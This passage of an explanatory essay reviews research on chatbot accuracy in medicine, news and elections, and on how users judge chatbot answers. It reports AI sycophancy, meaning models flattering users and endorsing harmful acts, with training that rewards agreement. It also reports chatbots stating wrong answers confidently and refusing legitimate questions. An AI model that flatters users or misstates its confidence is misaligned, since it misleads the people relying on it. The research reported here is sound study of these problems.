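The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally call in specialists for such obscure cases. The journal also picks cases for their difficulty, so the physicians' scores don't mean that doctors misdiagnose 64% of their ordinary patients. Every case ends in a diagnosis worth publishing, so the test can't show how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone who only has a cold. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

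Even so, the result matters for comparing trust in doctors and AI. Americans in Pew's survey rated doctors' health information as far more accurate than chatbots'. If someone applied that ranking to MAI-DxO and chose a generalist working alone for emergency cases like the simulated ones, they would be choosing the less accurate source, by 33 percentage points. They might still want the doctor, who can examine and treat them, but not for a more accurate diagnosis.

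### What broadcasters found when they checked the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the most quoted audit of chatbots on news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages. They assessed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

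The study found that 45% of answers had at least one "significant issue". Sourcing problems were the most common kind, at 31%, and included attributing false claims to a broadcaster that never made them. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 20% of answers contained invented details or outdated information. Some answers also presented opinion or satire as fact. ASIS reports that 81% of answers had a problem of some kind when minor ones are included. The companion guide also lists an over-confident tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions among the faults.

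The 20% is therefore the closest of these figures to an error rate. A bad link makes a correct fact harder to check, but the reader still comes away with a true belief. Poor sourcing hurts broadcasters more directly than it hurts readers, because chatbots reuse broadcasters' journalism and compete for their audience. The EBU (2025) is also pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and digital services. The journalists were rating a competitor and deciding which of its faults were significant, though that doesn't make their judgements wrong.

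One product also did much to raise the averages. Significant sourcing problems affected 72% of Gemini's answers but fewer than 25% for each of the others, and Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged

**(4 × 45 − 76) / 3 ≈ 35%**

with a significant issue. The assistants were improving, too. On questions about the BBC's own news, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in this one.

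### Ninety-five per cent right on the day's news

A later study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), came closer to measuring reliability. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about each day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 means little.

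Multiple choice makes the task easier, because the right answer is among the options. When the researchers repeated one day's test without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The BBC's stories are also easy to find on the web, so questions about a small local paper's stories would probably have been harder.

These scores look far better than the broadcasters' 45%, partly because the models were newer but also because of what each test counts. A multiple-choice answer makes one claim, while a chatbot's usual answer makes many, and a single mistake is enough to mark the whole answer as faulty. If each claim has a chance e of being wrong, and errors are independent, then for an answer with n claims

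**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ**

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Long answers can therefore have high error rates even when nearly everything in them is true. Whether an error matters depends on which claim is wrong and whether the user needs it.

### How to vote, and everything else about an election

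In early 2024, the journalist Julia Angwin and the scholar Alondra Nelson tested five leading models on questions such as how to register to vote. Half the answers were inaccurate, according to Fast Company. Chatbots now do much better on this kind of question. *AI and Elections*, by the American nonprofit States United, reports two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google Search's AI summaries. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

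The zero is a little less impressive than it sounds because, partway through the second round, Google's tool began to return bare lists of links for election questions, and a list of links can't state a wrong deadline. All 79 responses from one test account were lists, as were many others, so at most 323 of the 402 were written answers. States United also scored incompleteness separately from inaccuracy. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and Thania Sanchez of States United said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that a voter may conclude that only the two people named are running. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses.

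States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The reply mentioned making AI search more profitable, which the report treats as an acknowledgement of the company's motives. But a chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions isn't a company statement and may be only a plausible guess.

Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, got much worse results in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test that put 3,136 questions on politics, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The figure was nearly 36% for questions about elections, and nearly 52% for Grok's election answers, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In one large error, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas's health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%,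 when the approved average was about 22%.

The most dramatic figure, that 90% of election answers were flawed, includes answers faulted for political bias or poor sources, such as a citation to Chinese state media. Like the broadcasters' 45%, it isn't a rate of factual errors.

Forum AI's 36% is consistent with States United's zero because the questions were so different. A registration deadline has one official answer that a chatbot can look up. Forum AI's election-related topics included public opinion, the economy and Iran, where answers tend to be longer and contain more figures that can be wrong.

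AI judges scored the answers that Forum AI calls "expert-judged", after the company had adjusted them until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. Because the judges still disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, ChatGPT's 9% error rate is not very precise, though those disagreements could hardly account for the whole gap between ChatGPT's rate and Grok's 43%. Forum AI also has an interest in showing that AI needs outside evaluation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

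### Foreign propaganda, with search engines for comparison

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared chatbots with search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

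On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots pointed out the false premise. NPR compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries at the top of search results failed most often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

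The scoring was lenient on search engines. A page of results passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, even though a reader might click on one that did. That makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. But the test was small, with 30 questions, and all the stories were false. A program that disputed everything would have scored perfectly, so the test can't show how often chatbots cast doubt on true reports.

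Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Microsoft said it tells users they are reading AI output and encourages them to check the sources. The questions NPR shared with the company no longer produce an AI summary.

No students took the test, but Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic", and he may well be right.

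### The missing human result

No reporter or election official took the other news and election tests either, so the results don show whether a reader with a question about an election should ask a chatbot or a political reporter. Forum AI's audit suggests that about 36% of the chatbot's answers will contain an error, which is a reason to double-check them. But the chatbot would still be the better choice if a reporter writing answers of the same length made an error in 50% of them, and the worse choice if the reporter made an error in only 20%.

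Some tests treated the human institution's own information as the correct answer, so the institution could not be marked wrong. States United checked every claim against official state election websites, and Suzgun and colleagues scored chatbots against BBC articles. One BBC article in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that gave the English-language figure was marked wrong, whichever figure is closer to the truth. The researchers attribute about a third of all errors to chatbots finding a source on the right topic that gave different details. Some of these errors are plain mistakes, such as giving crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, but others reflect disagreements between publishers.

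Official websites are still a sensible standard for checking answers about voting rules, because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it. But voters may instead phone the county office, ask a neighbour or rely on a vague memory of the last election, and these studies didn't measure how often those sources are right.

A fair test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put the same 200 questions to chatbots, to journalists with ten minutes and a search engine, and to election office staff, then have graders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The result would probably depend on the question. A county clerk should do better than any chatbot on questions about the county's own polling places, but might well do worse on questions about another state's rules.

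### Why a good record on one task misleads on another

The best chatbot in one audit can be among the worst in another:

| Chatbot | Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026: questions right | Forum AI, May 2026: answers with no factual error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.0% (GPT-5) | 91% |
| Gemini | 93.7% (Pro), 95.6% (Flash) | 75% |
| Claude | 90.4% (Sonnet) | 59% |
| Grok | 95.0% | 57% |

ChatGPT came first in one test and last of these chatbots in the other, while Grok went from near the top to the bottom. Updates between February and May may explain some of the reversal, and so may the different graders. The tasks also differ. Finding one detail in today's news depends mostly on search, while a long answer about the economy gives a chatbot many more chances to make mistakes. Good sources don't guarantee a good answer either, since Claude had the highest average score for source quality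 in Forum AI's audit.

Small changes in a question can matter as much as the choice of chatbot. Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in some of their questions, much as a user might misremember a story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A user who expected the normal accuracy would overtrust the chatbot by at least 18 percentage points on these questions (88% minus 70%), and perhaps by far more. They would have no warning, because they wouldn't know they had misremembered anything.

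Accuracy also depends on where the user lives. Chatbots averaged 79% on news questions in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in each of the other five languages. They write Hindi fluently, but their search tools often led them to English pages. Within the United States, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor in all of their answers about Arizona and 44.4% of those about Pennsylvania. Arizona had a changing field of at least nine candidates, which probably explains much of the difference.

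New versions are mostly more accurate. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% of Microsoft's hard cases and o3 diagnosed 78.6%, so someone who gave up on medical chatbots after trying GPT-4o may now trust them too little. But a chatbot can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks, as when Google's tool stopped explaining how to vote and gave links instead.

### Which comparisons are like for like

Only the medical study gave people and AI the same task and the same pass mark.

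| Test | AI result | Human or other result | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, very hard cases (2026) | 83% correct | Physicians with references 36% | Yes, for simulated cases and generalists working alone |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases (2026) | 80% correct | Physicians 47% | Yes, with the same limits |
| EBU and BBC (2025) | 45% of answers with a significant issue, 20% with invented or outdated details | None | No |
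| Suzgun and colleagues (2026) | 69% to 96% correct | None, and BBC articles were the answer key | No |
| States United (2026) | No factual errors found, but many incomplete answers | None, and official websites were the answer key | No |
| Forum AI (2026) | About 36% of election answers with a factual error | None | No |
| NPR and NewsGuard (2026) | About three-quarters of false stories debunked | Search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than chatbots did | Partly: same questions, easier pass mark for search engines |

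## Can people tell when a chatbot is right?

People mostly can't tell when a chatbot is right, at least on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. In experiments, they are nearly as confident in a chatbot's wrong answers as in its right ones, and many keep following a chatbot that is always wrong unless someone shows them the correct answers. They do better when they already know something about the subject. Much of this evidence comes from models that are now old. In several newer experiments, the researchers made sure the chatbot was wrong, so the results show how people react to errors but not how often they encounter them.

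### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 301 Americans. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from three models that are now old. Some participants saw answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, and others saw answers by GPT-4o mini to trivia questions.

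The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which ordinary users never see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with discrimination scores of about 0.75 for the two exam models and 0.78 for the trivia model, where 0.5 is chance. Users scored only 0.59 or 0.60 with each model. On the exam questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 29 points, and people who thought they knew the topic well did no better than people who didn't.

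The overestimate comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They took questions from across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would look badly overconfident on these questions, even if expecting 85% is reasonable for everyday ones. The low discrimination is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't depend on how confident people are on average.

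In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People lowered their own confidence when the model expressed doubt. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, users' confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So users had originally misjudged answers partly because the explanations didn't convey the model's uncertainty.

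However, knowing when to doubt the model did not help people answer the exam questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who have another source, and these participants had none.

When users ask a current chatbot how sure it is, the reply is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a test in which models from six companies rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 72% had a confidence rating of about 80 or more, and only 9% had one below 50. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found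 that current models are, on average, more confident than accurate.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how well 15 models judged their own answers to 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best judge, and newer models did not always do better than older ones. Two models did better than the human tester.

### Good and bad advice from doctors, lawyers and models

Medical advice is harder to judge than a trivia answer because it can be partly right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, an American website where physicians answer the public. They had GPT-3, a very old model, answer the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. Three groups of about 100 lay people then judged a selection of answers by doctors and by GPT-3. The second group, who did not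 know who had written what, gave these ratings:

| | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, since the differences between those two columns could be due to chance. They barely distinguished good AI answers from bad ones. For yes-or-no judgements like those in the first row, the discrimination score is

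**0.50 + (0.95 − 0.87) / 2 = 0.54**

which is even closer to chance than the scores in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

The accuracy labels in this test are less reliable than they seem. Three "maybe" ratings out of four were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so not all of these answers were false. The physicians who rated the answers also knew that AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than their label implies, and the lay people less gullible than the paper's title suggests. The doctors' answers were also terse, and some were full of typing errors. Readers found them harder to understand, which probably reduced their trust in them.

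*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) tested how 288 people in Britain judged legal advice in three experiments. It used 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each answered by a British lawyer and by GPT-4o. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. When they didn't know the source, they gave the model's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a repeat of the experiment again favoured the model. Naming the source raised the lawyers' ratings more than the model's. A separate group who knew the source gave the model's advice 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, which is not a significant difference.

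In the third experiment, participants who weren't told the source could still distinguish the model's advice from the lawyers' more often than chance. Shekar and colleagues' participants did no better than chance with medical answers, guessing the source correctly only about half the time.

Nobody graded the legal advice, so the study can't show that people preferred worse advice. But in some cases the lawyer's answer and the model's answer conflicted on the law. One person asked about a council that had rejected a coloured metal fence. The model's advice was to comply with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who doesn't know planning law has little basis for choosing between the two answers except how they are written.

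### Where the right diagnosis gets lost

A person can end up with the wrong answer even when using a reliable chatbot, because they have to write the question and then decide what to take from the reply. Typical accuracy tests don't measure either step, since they give the model a complete question and score its answer directly.

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Bean and colleagues, about 1,300 people in Britain read medical scenarios, then said what condition might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all old models now, while a control group used whatever sources they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care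 about 56% of the time, and their users did so less than 45% of the time.

Users often left out symptoms the scenario had given them, so the model worked from incomplete information. It still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations. Many users then left that condition out of their final answer, often because the model had suggested several and they picked the wrong one. About half of the roughly 60-point gap between the models' score and their users' score therefore arose before the model made its suggestions, and about half afterwards.

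Newer models still do little to prevent the first kind of loss. *LexPilot* (2026) examined lay people's questions about Chinese civil cases and picked out those that omitted details essential to the outcome. GPT-5.4 flagged the information as inadequate for only 7.3% of these questions, and two leading Chinese models did so for even fewer. The models often gave generic advice or predicted a verdict too early. A lawyer would normally ask for the missing facts first.

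A tidy case summary, by contrast, already contains some of the expert's work, because its writer had to decide which symptoms mattered. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this point about a study that used cases written by clinicians and found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. When the later paper tested more natural conversations, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. Forcing a model to choose A, B, C or D could lower its score on a single case from 100% to 0%.

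This complicates any comparison between a model's exam score and its users' results, because a test's format can create or hide errors. Format could explain some of the 60-point loss that Bean and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. This objection applies less to their comparison with the control group, since both groups answered the same questions.

### Learning that a chatbot is unreliable

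People can learn how far to trust a chatbot if they find out which of its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. In the first three, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "adviser", which was GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

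In the first four conversations, some students had an adviser that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. The table shows how often the student then agreed with the adviser.

| Fifth question | Did students see the correct answers after each conversation? | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
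|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied less on the bad adviser, but their reliance was still high, at 61%, even though it had just been wrong four times in a row. Students who didn't see the answers followed the good and bad advisers about equally often. The bad adviser's 10-point lead in the last row could easily be due to chance.

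In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, these students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how often the adviser was wrong. The adviser that had been wrong four times got 4.0 and the one that had been right got 3.0. The students were somewhat more suspicious of the adviser that had been wrong, but this did not change what they did.

Prior knowledge helped somewhat. The first conversation in these experiments was always about a question the student felt confident about, rightly or wrongly. Across the first two experiments, the adviser persuaded the student in 84% of these conversations when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the fifth question, which students were unsure about, the adviser was no more persuasive when it was right. The third experiment did not clearly repeat the first-conversation result, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

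The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers in conversations with 386 American adults. All participants saw the correct answers as they went along. In the last conversation, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. People may find it easier to spot a mistaken person than a mistaken chatbot, but the difference between the two patterns was not statistically significant.

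A normal chatbot isn't instructed to defend a false answer, so its everyday mistakes may be easier to expose by asking questions. But normal users rarely find out whether its answers were right. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a job application and gets rejected can't tell whether the advice was to blame, and many historical or political questions are never settled.

### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

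Having a chatbot to hand can also make people less aware of what they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that are hard to find in text online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

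In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. The second experiment also measured confidence, on what amounts to a percentage scale:

| | Average confidence | Questions answered correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 29.6 | 28% | About 2 points |
| With AI | 75.9 | 10% | About 66 points |

Without AI, people had a very accurate sense of how little they knew. Access to the AI made them much more confident and much less accurate. It made little difference whether they had asked for the advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested, as AI summaries do in search results, and people declined to answer only 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

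Financial incentives helped participants with AI a little in the second experiment. When they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for the AI's advice less often and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. People without AI got 33% right with the same incentives.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed the experiment to show the worst case. They also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were often right, though all three failed on the hardest question. People who usually get good answers from a chatbot have some reason to believe it about a film they can't remember.

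In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI was right or wrong, which lets us compare how much following it helps and how much it hurts. Across three experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. People solved about 46% of the puzzles on their own, 71% when the AI gave the right answer and 31% when it gave a wrong one, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Access to the AI raised their confidence even when its advice was wrong.

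Suppose the AI is right on a share r of such puzzles, and that people react to its errors in the same way however rare they are. Access to it then raises their score when

**71r + 31(1 − r) > 46, so r > 37.5%**

An AI that is right half the time would therefore still help these people on average, even though they often accept its wrong answers. An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't detect this benefit.

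### How often people check

People could make up for poor judgement by checking answers elsewhere, and many say they do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68.0% said they always verify factual content and 51.6% said they always verify numbers. Some described checking as routine, even when they trusted the chatbot. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking only to a moderate degree on average, and 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to do it. The study concluded that they did not check consistently or systematically.

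*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used the sources that chatbots cited, and found that they seldom checked them. ChatGPT's users were the most diligent, but even they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%. Users were highly satisfied with most of the systems and often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources, even when the system's references were less accurate.

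The 68% and the 12% measure different things. People can check a fact through a search engine or a colleague without clicking the chatbot's links, and they have less reason to check in a study than when filing a tax return. But such a wide gap is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people about their own checking, including the Reuters Institute's survey on how often chatbot users click through to news sources.

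Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that individual habit was the strongest influence, and that people who trusted chatbots more were less inclined to check outside sources. Trusting users are therefore less likely to discover errors that might reduce their trust. People who knew more about how chatbots work did not check more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest they were better at judging what they found.

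### Do better models make the problem smaller?

Better models reduce overtrust on average unless people's expectations rise as fast as accuracy does. The overestimates measured for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are therefore a poor guide to how much people overestimate current models. No study described here gave users the same questions with an old model and a new one, so the studies don't show whether overtrust has fallen.

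There is less reason to expect people to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability depends on what the user knows and on the cues in the answer. A better model doesn't increase its users' knowledge of a subject such as planning law, and current models still state most of their wrong answers with high confidence. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because they will tend to be on obscure questions that users know least about, such as the film detail that all three newer models failed to answer correctly.

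Noticing errors also matters less on average when there are fewer of them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a wrong answer from the AI lowered people's success rate from 46% to 31%. If they could recognise and ignore every wrong answer, their overall score would rise by

**15 × (1 − r) percentage points**

which is 7.5 points if the AI is right half the time and 1.5 points if it is right 90% of the time. This average treats all errors as equally serious, which is fair for puzzles but not for drug doses.

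Checking also becomes less rewarding as chatbots become more accurate. A user who checks answers at random finds, on average, one error in every 5 checks if the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and one in every 50 if it is wrong 2% of the time, so many people will reasonably stop checking. A user who checks half of the first chatbot's answers misses 10 errors per 100 answers, while a user who checks none of the second's misses 2. The second user is better off if they ask the same kinds of questions, but may be worse off if the chatbot's good record persuades them to rely on it for decisions where a single error can do serious harm.

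## What makes people trust a chatbot too much or too little?

People tend to overtrust a chatbot when its answers look well founded or take their side, whether or not the answers are right. They tend to undertrust it after seeing it make a mistake, and they often rate a text lower when they learn that AI wrote it. Most remedies researchers have tried make people more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones. Showing sources works slightly better, and users like it, but most never open the links.

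### Explanations and confident wording

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictitious chatbot called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

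| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 0.48 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.53 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.52 |

Two of the discrimination scores are below chance (0.5) because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its right ones.

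Explanations made participants more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. In principle, an explanation can also expose an error, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still agreed with the answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

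Confident wording has a similar but smaller effect. In the main experiment of *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as a starting dose five times too high. The researchers randomly added signals of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the random confidence signals affected people's judgement as much as whether the answer was right.

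### A friendly manner

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested the common worry that human-like chatbots invite misplaced trust. Their study included 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some chatted with a version of GPT-4o that had a human name, used emojis, varied its response speed and asked friendly follow-up questions. Others got a plainer version with a robot icon. Participants rated the friendliest version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not more intelligent or competent. It did not raise trust in every country, whether the researchers measured trust with survey questions or with a game played for money.

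These were short chats about harmless topics, so they don't show whether people accept more mistakes from a friendly chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* suggests that they do. In that experiment, 199 people answered six obscure questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot that was wrong half the time. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the warm chatbot gave them, even though they were free to look up the correct ones.

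Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, all now old, to give warmer answers. The models' error rate on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The researchers also retrained three of the models to sound cold, which did about as well as before or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors.

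### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It is harder to spot than a warm tone because it affects the advice itself. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

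That figure combines different tests. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at 87%. If it means a relative increase of 48%, they were at about 58%.

Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

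Given 6,560 statements about deception, forgery and other harmful acts, a typical model explicitly endorsed or criticised the act in only 1,432 cases. The endorsement rate among such explicit replies was 47%, so a typical model explicitly endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of all cases.

To test how such agreement affects people, Cheng and colleagues then had 800 Americans each discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

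The researchers couldn't know who was really at fault in these conflicts, but they had better evidence in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. People who received agreeing advice were 1.5 to 2 points more convinced that they were right than people who received critical advice. None of the experiments included neutral advice, so some of each difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, not from agreement making them surer.

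Across the experiments, people rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that had given it. They also trusted that chatbot 6% to 9% more and often described it as objective or fair. In the imagined disputes, this meant that people put more trust in the chatbot that disagreed with the forum's consensus.

### How training can reward agreement

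These preferences can affect how the next model behaves, because companies commonly train chatbots partly on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second program learns to predict which one they will prefer. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the program scores those answers highly and the chatbot learns to agree more. Users then approve of its answers more often, and the company may use that approval in the next round of training. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots similarly explain so much because people tend to prefer long answers.

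Even a mild preference for agreement can be enough if raters often miss mistakes. Suppose a user holds a false belief. An answer that agrees with it gains b points for being agreeable and loses c points if the rater notices the mistake, which happens with probability p. On average, training rewards agreement when

**b > p × c**

Even if raters deduct five times as many points for a mistake they notice as they add for agreement, agreeing still raises the score on average as long as they notice fewer than one mistake in five.

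Cheng and colleagues think this kind of training has probably already made models more sycophantic, though they didn't train any models to test this. Companies can reverse the effect when it becomes embarrassing. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, according to a BBC report that Cheng and colleagues cite.

### After a mistake

In 2015, well before ChatGPT, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation. People estimating numbers followed the same advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a person.

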